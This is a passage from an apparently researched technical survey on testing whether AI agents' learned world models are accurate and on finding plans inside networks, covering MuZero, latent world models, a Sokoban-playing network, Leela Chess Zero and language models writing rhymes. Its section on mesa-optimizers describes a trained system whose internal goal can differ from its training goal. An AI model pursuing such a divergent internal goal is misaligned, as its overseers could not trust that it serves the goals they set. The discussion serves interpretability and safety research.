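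Language models can also act as text decoders. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of these models' free-text answers were too generic to check, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines cases in which such a model doesn't report a concept that is present.

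*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can be trained without correct answers. One network describes a language model's internal state in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the internal states. The descriptions can still contain false details, such as the name of a king who is never mentioned in a text about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring words.

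Applying this method to a robot would bring back part of the original problem. Both networks start as copies of the language model under study, and they first learn to connect its internal states with written summaries of the text it was reading. A robot's latent states come from camera images, so people would have to supply the descriptions, which could include only what they noticed.

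## Testing whether the learned model predicts its environment

Someone who has decoded a rollout still has to check whether the environment would change as the rollout predicts. The agent's success is weak evidence that the prediction is accurate, because a policy or value network can compensate for the model's errors.

### How accurate MuZero's model is

The decoded Gomoku tree contained impossible positions, but it didn't show how much such errors matter for planning. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (a version of Lunar Lander without randomness) and 20 to play Breakout. Starting from states the agents visited, they compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of h actions with the rewards those actions really earned:

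error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ uₖ |, for k = 0 to h − 1

Here r is the real reward, u is the predicted reward and γ is the discount. This calculation doesn't use the value network, so it can't mask errors in the model. The test is also fair for a value-equivalent model, which only has to predict rewards and values correctly.

For the agent's usual behaviour, the errors were close to zero over a few steps and grew as the sequences got longer. They grew even within the lengths used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout), so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that had produced their training data.

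The models' predictions were worse for actions the agents seldom took. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of a fixed length, such as the 2⁸ = 256 ways to push the cart left or right eight times, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to follow them. In all three environments, the less likely sequences had larger errors. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better plan if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it. It also matters for safety, because a competent robot rarely has accidents, so its model gets little training in predicting them.

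### Search with the learned model and with the true one

He and his colleagues then ran the same tree search with MuZero's model and with the true environment. They replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts, again to isolate the model. They ran each search with and without guidance from the policy network, giving every action the same prior probability P in the unguided search.

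Unguided search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, searching the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from searching the true environment. In Breakout, the guided search never beat the policy network.

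The guidance helps because the policy network gives high probabilities to actions the agent often takes, which also have the most training data. With equal visit counts, an action with P = 0.01 gets one-fiftieth of the exploration bonus U of an action with P = 0.5, so the search spends little time on rarely taken actions, where the model is inaccurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found that the sequences explored with guidance had smaller value errors than those explored without it.

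A search tree can therefore look sensible even when the model is poor, because the policy network may have steered the search towards the sensible parts. He et al. speculate that the model mainly helps by giving MuZero a more powerful way to represent policies and values, but they didn't test this. Their results cover only the original MuZero, and later versions with extra training losses might do better.

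### How much planning helps after training

Earlier work at DeepMind had already suggested that a trained MuZero agent often needs little planning. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested versions of MuZero that used its full search at different stages. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9×9 Go, and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100:

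| When the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Never (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

By the end of training, the policy network had learned most of what search could add. Search after training helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The result for Go is consistent with the large gap between AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search.

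In a separate comparison that left out Go, search after training added 7.4 percentage points. Raising the number of rounds to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because longer rollouts accumulated errors. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator improved the median by only about 2 points. In most of these tasks the agents could do well with no model at all, so this small improvement doesn't mean that the learned model was nearly perfect.

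A badly guided search can fail even with a perfect model. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which expands all actions equally instead of following the policy network. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator. With the simulator, the value network was the only learned part left, so it must have been wrong about states the agent rarely reached. Someone who finds a planning agent making a bad choice should therefore check its value estimates as well as its predictions.

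### What makes a world model faithful

These MuZero studies test predicted rewards and the plans that depend on them. An inspector who wants to know whether a rollout shows the right events needs a stricter standard. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions once the encoder has seen enough observations:

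- Dynamics equivariance: f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. The dynamics model f̂ takes the latent state z and the action a, and predicts exactly the latent state that the encoder will compute after the real action.
- State sufficiency: if z = z′, then s = s′. Two different states s and s′ of the environment never share a latent state.

The delivery robot's two-state model satisfies dynamics equivariance but lacks state sufficiency, because it records only the door. Another model might record the door, the light and the person perfectly, yet wrongly predict that the door stays closed when the robot presses the button. That model would have state sufficiency but lack dynamics equivariance. An inspector could decode every current state correctly even though every rollout involving the button was wrong.

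A value-equivalent model can be useful without being faithful, but anyone using a rollout to learn what would happen to the person needs both conditions to hold for the facts about the person.

### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure dynamics equivariance with latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The inspector first records many episodes of observations and actions. For each one, the model encodes the start and then applies its dynamics H times, using the recorded actions but no new observations. The inspector compares the result ẑ with z, the latent state that the encoder computes from the real observations up to step H:

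LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

The sums run over the episodes, and z̄ is the average of z. LRC is the same R² score used for probes, weighted toward the parts of the latent state that vary most. Suppose the latent state is a single number, and its real values in four episodes are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the model predicts 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, the squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared distances from the average of 2.5 add up to 5, so LRC is 90%.

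LRC doesn't need labeled recordings, so it is practical for a robot whose true state is unknown. But it takes its correct answers from the model's own encoder, as TD-MPC2's loss does, so a delivery robot whose latent state recorded only the light would score 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also use probes to check what the latent state contains. To test whether LRC correlates with real accuracy, they decoded the predicted latent states into positions and velocities and compared these with the simulator's values. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.81.

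A retrieval test can reveal some high scores that mean little. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a predicted latent state is closer to the real future than to 512 wrong alternatives. One model, trained on images of a cart and pole, had an LRC of 95% one second ahead but picked out the right future only 39% of the time. That is far above chance (about 0.2%), but much less impressive than the LRC suggests.

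### High rewards from inaccurate models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright, in CartPole it does this by moving a cart, and in Reacher it moves the tip of a two-part arm to a target. They trained each design on the true positions and velocities, and separately on camera images, with four training runs in each case. For each task, they computed LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions, chosen to cover a wide range of states.

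Ten steps ahead in CartPole, the average LRC was:

| Model | Trained on true states | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards from images. LeWorldModel predicted much better but averaged only 151 points, compared with 757 when trained on true states. It has no policy or value network, so it depends entirely on planning with its model, and swinging up the pole requires planning more than 30 steps ahead. At 0.02 seconds per step, 30 steps are only 0.6 seconds of simulated time, though another passage in the paper gives 0.3 seconds.

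Random actions might take these models into states their own controllers would never reach. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the tests on episodes produced by each model's own controller. High rewards still went together with low consistency, and LRC was the same or lower in almost every case.

They also examined a large TD-MPC2 model that other researchers had trained on 30 tasks, with true states instead of images as input. Across the tasks, the correlation between its reward and its LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and comparing different tasks doesn't show whether a more accurate model would earn more reward on any one of them. But in several tasks, including most of the walking ones, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero, so a high reward doesn't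 show that the model predicts well.

### Where the errors come from

Low consistency can come from the encoder, the dynamics model, or both. Nonlinear probes recovered positions from the latent states with errors of 0 to 7% in most cases, where 100% is the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Errors for velocities were 3 to 22%, and models trained on images did much worse than those trained on true states. This makes sense because a single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving.

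To test how much the missing velocities mattered, the researchers trained new CartPole models on the true velocities along with the images. During the test rollouts, the models received the velocities only at the start. TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWorldModel's rose from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, perhaps because the velocities reached its encoder but not the part that predicts the next state. Missing velocities therefore explain some of the errors, but not all.

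A model can also fail to learn the dynamics because of how its input encodes the state, even when the input contains all the information it needs. The researchers gave LeWorldModel the true CartPole state, scrambled with formulas that lost no information. As the formulas became more complex, both LRC and reward fell.

Probes alone would not detect a faulty dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true CartPole simulator as the planner's world model and added noise to its predictions. Probes could still read the current state perfectly, but LRC and reward both fell. When they instead added noise to the encoder and kept the dynamics exact, LRC could collapse while decoding and reward stayed high, because small errors at the start grew during the rollout. So a low LRC alone isn't enough to tell whether the encoder or the dynamics model is at fault.

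### Removing the networks that compensate

TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead, using a value network to estimate all later rewards and a policy network to suggest actions to try. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with the encoder and dynamics model alone, without retraining either. To score plans without those networks, they trained a probe to decode positions and velocities from latent states. The planner then searched for actions whose decoded outcomes came closest to a goal, such as a motionless upright pole.

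This planner earned about 900 points in Pendulum and CartPole with models trained on true states, matching the complete agent, once it looked 20 to 50 steps ahead. With models trained on images, it reached only about 550 in Pendulum and 400 in CartPole. In Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough to score about 950 with either kind of model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the removed networks had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

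This is good evidence, but the probe may account for part of the drop. It was trained on latent states from real observations and may decode imagined ones less accurately, especially if velocities are already hard to decode. The success with true states shows that the method can work, but it doesn't rule out this problem for images.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as "controlled counterexamples" to the assumption that successful control requires an accurate model. They tested three designs, mostly on simple tasks without randomness, and don't claim that every latent world model fails this way. Schmidt and colleagues, from the same group, have since trained models on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps and reached an average LRC of 96 to 98% one second ahead. Planning with these models solved Pendulum and Reacher from images, but not CartPole.

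### How far ahead a model can guide a robot

Accurate predictions are also not enough for good planning. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied simulated robot arms doing tasks such as opening a drawer. Their models combined a frozen vision network, such as V-JEPA 2, with a dynamics model trained on the robot's actions.

At points in a successful demonstration, the researchers compared the expert's actions over the next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The model predicted the latent states that each option would lead to, and the researchers scored the option by how close any of those states came to the latent state of a later image from the demonstration. They defined the plannable range as the greatest number of steps to that later image at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert's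 actions. The range was five to ten steps, depending on the vision network, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. In recordings of a real robot, it was zero to five steps.

A dynamics model 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't extend the range. The researchers then let the planner use the real simulator, which makes no errors. With five-step rollouts, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The planner failed because it judged short rollouts by their distance from a faraway target. To pick something up, for example, a gripper may first have to make a move that increases this distance. When the learned model's rollouts extended all the way to the target, it ranked the expert's actions reliably for targets at least twenty steps ahead.

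The same factors mattered when the learned model controlled the robot:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no new observations | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, new observation after each step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, new observations, same computation | 47% |
| Five-step rollouts, new observations, subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, which a robot working on its own wouldn't have. Subgoals from demonstrations also helped the model choose among eight actions proposed by a separate robot policy, which raised that policy's success rate from 65% to 77%. Alrasheed and colleagues didn't test designs such as TD-MPC2, which learn their latent states together with rewards and values.

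Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a similar problem in a LeWorldModel agent that moves between two rooms. The model's prediction error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming nothing moved, and a linear probe could read the agent's position almost perfectly. Yet the agent reached only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Its planner minimised the distance between latent states, but this distance stopped growing once the goal was far enough away and then shrank slightly, so moving away from the goal could look like progress. When Singh replaced this distance with a network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images, success rose to 98% without any change to the world model.

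This repair depends on accurate rollouts. The learned score raised success only from 14% to 34% with a different set of LeWorldModel weights that predicted less accurately. Singh tested one environment, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

### An order of tests

An inspector can start with tests that need only recordings. The first compares the model's predictions with the assumption that nothing changes, and the second feeds the model the wrong actions. If the wrong actions hardly raise the error, the model's predictions depend little on what the agent does. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes this second test on a real robot that pushes a block. Swapping in other actions that the planner had considered raised the one-step error by only about 9%, so the predictions depended on the action, but not very much.

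The inspector can compute LRC for several horizons, at least up to the length of the planner's rollouts. The recordings should include unusual behaviour, because a planner considers actions that lead outside the training data, as *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) points out. Low prediction error alone doesn't show that a model is useful for planning. In *VPFlow* (2026), training a model to predict its own next latent state cut that error almost to zero on one task, but success fell from 79% to 0%. The encoder had learned a latent state that was trivial to predict. A retrieval test and probes for the facts of interest can catch this problem.

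With a simulator, the inspector can try many action sequences from the same starting state. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sequences by the model's predicted outcomes, then by the encoded real outcomes, and compares both rankings with the true physical results. In Reacher, the rank correlation with the true results was 0.46 for LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes and 0.98 for the encoded real outcomes, so the encoder and the score were working and the problem was in the dynamics model. In a cube task, even the encoded real outcomes had a correlation near zero, so better predictions wouldn't have helped.

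Comparing rankings matters because overall error can mislead. Suppose three actions have true values of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 4, 5 and 6 has an average squared error of 9 but still ranks the best action first. Predicting 2 for all three reduces the error to 0.67 but gives no basis for choosing among them.

Researchers can also use a simulator to check whether the model has learned general rules or memorised familiar sequences. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2's ten-step predictions for a pendulum with those of a program that looks up the most similar recorded state. TD-MPC2 did significantly better in six of seven training setups. But when they altered its latent state and made the matching change in the simulator, the error in its predicted response averaged 129 to 161% of the true response. Predicting no response would have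 given an error of 100%. The study was small and assumed a linear relationship between latent states and observations, so part of the error could come from translating between them.

Finally, the inspector can change the agent itself, by removing the search, removing the value and policy networks, or replacing the learned model with the simulator. The results of all these tests point to different faults:

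| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions barely increase the error | The model mostly ignores actions, so its rollouts don't show their consequences |
| High LRC, but probes can't find a fact | The encoder left the fact out, or stores it in a form the probe can't read |
| Probes work, but LRC is low | The dynamics model is wrong, or small encoding errors grow during the rollout |
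| High LRC for usual behaviour only | The model lacks experience of other behaviour, so rollouts of unusual actions are unreliable |
| Real outcomes rank correctly, predicted ones don't | The dynamics model is wrong |
| Even real outcomes rank incorrectly | The encoder or the planner's score is at fault |
| Planning fails even with the true simulator | The rollouts are too short, or the score or value network is wrong |
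| High reward, but planning fails without the value and policy networks | Those networks compensate for a poor model |
| Removing the search barely lowers the reward | The policy network can choose good actions without the model |

When removing the search makes little difference, the rollouts may explain little about why the agent acts as it does. Any planning the agent still does must happen inside the policy network, where there is no search tree to inspect for the alternatives.

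## Finding plans in networks that have no separate world model

A policy network without a separate world model could act entirely by reflex, recognising a type of situation and taking the action that usually works in it. It could also plan, by working out internally what a series of actions would lead to. The difference matters to an inspector because a planner can reach its goal through actions that nobody has seen it take. The proof that general agents contain world models doesn't show whether a given network plans or acts by reflex.

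Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. To find plans, they first guess which concepts a planner would use. For the delivery robot, one might be "the robot will press the door button on this trip". They then train a probe to predict the concept from the network's activity. The training labels are easy to collect, because the researchers only have to record what the agent does later. They watch how the probe's output changes while the agent is choosing, then edit the activity to represent a different plan and see whether the agent carries it out.

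### A network that benefits from waiting

Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

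The network has three layers, each with a memory made of 32 grids called channels. A channel holds one number for every square of the board. The layers run three times for each move, so the network goes through nine stages of computation before it outputs an action. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the early language model GPT-2 small.

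The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour. When they made it stand still for six steps at the start of each level, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels, and the levels that needed this wait tended to have longer solutions. The agent had also learned to give itself extra time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, even though it lost points for every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

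Waiting in this way would help an agent that plans, but a network could also use the time to apply a long chain of heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't rule this out from behaviour alone.

### Probing for future pushes

Bush and colleagues trained their own version of the network and proposed two concepts for every square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never.

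Each probe had only 32 × 5 = 160 parameters, because it classified a square using just the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own behaviour. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets. Early in a level, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows matched its later behaviour better as the rounds went on.

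To test whether the agent used these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. If g is the layer's activity at a square, and w is the vector that the probe uses to detect a direction, the edit is

g′ = g + w

They added the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar size from untrained probes:

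| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes box by long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Arbitrary edits sometimes diverted the agent too, but the trained vectors worked much better in every layer. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode.

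Taufeeque and colleagues reached the same conclusion with similar probes, but had to edit their network more gently. Adding a fixed multiple of the probe's vector made it act at random. They instead made the smallest change that brought the probe's output up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

For example, if the activity h is (1, 0) and the probe's vector p is (1, 2), the output h·p is 1. To raise it to 6, the formula adds (1, 2) to h, which gives (2, 2). If the output is already high enough, the formula leaves h unchanged.

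They called this conclusive evidence for a plan that causes the agent's actions, but found very little evidence of search, in which an agent compares several plans. They couldn't find two plans represented at the same time, or any record of how good each plan was. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that are each active only occasionally. Neither the autoencoders nor the probes were enough to explain the algorithm that produced the plan.

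### Why the plan is a map of the board

The Sokoban network stores its plan as something like a map, with a direction on each square, rather than as the usual list of moves, such as "right, right, down". This format suits the network, which performs the same calculation at every square using information from the neighbouring squares. It also suits the game, since what happens on a square depends mainly on the squares next to it.

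The map mostly represents how boxes should move, since boxes and the obstacles around them make Sokoban difficult, and the direction in which a box must move largely determines where the agent has to stand. In single-move tests, editing the decoded box directions changed the action as intended 82.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for editing the agent's own directions. The agent's directions affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. Edits to its route worked best in the table above because those levels were designed so that the agent had to walk some distance before pushing a box.

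A map that stores one direction per square fails if two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network handles this with separate channels for the near and distant future. A long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and then the direction moves to a short-term channel.

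### How the plan grows and changes

For the 2025 paper, the researchers examined all 96 channels by hand. They classified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements of the boxes or the agent. Another 16 represent the next action or the positions of objects. They could not find a pattern in the other 21.

They tested this classification by repeatedly erasing what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting those channels respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels.

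Because individual channels had clear meanings, the researchers could read the algorithm from the weights that connect them. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row, its target is in column 7, and the floor between them is clear. In simplified form, the network builds the plan like this:

- Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on the "push right" channel at the box (column 2) and just before the target (column 6).
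- Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy this activity to the next square in line. The path grows from column 2 to 3 and from column 6 to 5, and the two parts meet at column 4.
- A wall or target adds negative activity, which stops the path from growing through it.

Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

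The same kernels also remove bad plans. If a wall blocks the row, they carry the wall's negative activity back along the path and erase the path square by square, which leaves room for another route. When the researchers removed the negative activity in one level, the agent ignored the wall.

When two routes are available, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the direction with the strongest activity wins. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes began with almost equal activity, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

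The researchers also used their account to predict how to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and on larger boards the long paths tended to fade. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 kept these paths stable and let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they had trained separately.

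### A partial world model inside the policy

The kernels contain part of a transition model (the researchers' term for a dynamics model). They encode where a box will be after a push in each direction, and the negative activity rules out pushes into walls. But the mechanism never has to produce the complete next board, so someone looking for a component that takes a board and an action and returns another board could miss this model entirely.

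The network also has what the researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call "sort of a value function". Targets raise the activity along a path, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the path with the most activity. Unlike a normal value, this activity doesn't fall as the route gets longer, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per step. The agent usually prefers short routes because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

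The researchers argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal optimisation. Safety researchers worry about such systems because their internal goal may differ from the training goal. The two goals do differ in this network, though harmlessly, because the path activity leaves out the cost of each step. Whether the label fits depends partly on how broadly one defines optimisation, and the researchers describe their own explanation as partial. Still, they have shown that it is possible to find a plan, part of a dynamics model and a rough value function in a network that nobody designed to have them.

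### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style chess engine, without its tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. Although it runs only once per move, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

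Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, which makes this possible to test. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then used a method called activation patching, running Leela on the original puzzle but replacing the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. If the replacement makes Leela much less likely to choose the right move, that square held information Leela needed.

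In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The network's attention heads move information between squares, and one head often moved it from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the single number that controlled this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

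These results show that Leela uses information about a later move, but not that it compares different lines of play. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner described to Daniel Filan an informal test of whether it does. In a few positions with two ways to force checkmate, interfering with one left Leela's evaluation high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead.

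Another explanation is that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. A reader of Jenner's online post about the paper suggested that Leela could learn to favour the knight move whenever the king is trapped in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. Such a pattern would also depend on h4, so the patching results don't completely rule out this explanation.

### Plans that the network overrides

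A network may find a correct plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, Leela's own value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the one after the move it chose.

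The later layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quiet ones. Steering the network away from safe play let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles. Without steering, Leela never played the winning lines found in its middle layers on these puzzles, so finding a line there was not enough to predict its move.

In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner calls his findings interesting science but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He doubts that a vague, high-level understanding of a network would be directly useful. Much of the concern about learned search is about general-purpose search with an explicit goal that someone could locate or replace, and he thinks Leela is unlikely to have such a goal. He told Filan that chess gives unusually clean results and that planning in language models might look quite different. His team also couldn't use their probe to make Leela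 choose another particular move, though other researchers had done this with the Sokoban agent. Subtracting the probe's direction often made Leela play worse, but so did unrelated changes.

### Planned words in language models

Language models are the most general agents in use. They write one token at a time, so a model could choose each word without preparing for later ones. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a model plans ahead, because the second line has to make sense and also end with a particular sound.

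In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To find out how it did this, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

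Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" made the line likely to end in "green" instead, but this worked only at the line break. Such changes also altered the words leading up to the rhyme to fit the new ending. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the approximate copy of it may have lacked the right features.

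*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning that a model doesn't write out. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare a suitable context for it. Predicting the word with a probe isn't enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

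The simplest test was a sentence beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for the planned word were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five helped models that had chosen wrongly, including some of the smaller ones.

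These features don't always match the language of the text. In a Spanish version of the task, the features responded to the planned word in English. Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares many features between languages, so a plan may not be stored in the words the model will write.

The results for longer plans conflict. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line around it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, probes could read the future rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. The others hardly used it and continued to rely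 on the word they had to rhyme with. None of these studies covers the strongest current models, so they can't show how far ahead such models plan.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A language model learns about the world mainly by predicting text, and it may be able to predict accurately without learning how the world works. This is easier to test with simulated planets, because the law that governs their motion is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. The 109-million-parameter model predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999.

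Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. The researchers trained it on 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions, and got a different formula for each of five groups of systems. The formula for one group made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

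The team also trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained them to output the board. The networks' boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This is similar to value equivalence, because distinguishing boards that allow the same moves does little to help a network that only predicts moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of its design. The design divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval a random code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It never fully did, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive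 to its own errors.

What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it could see:

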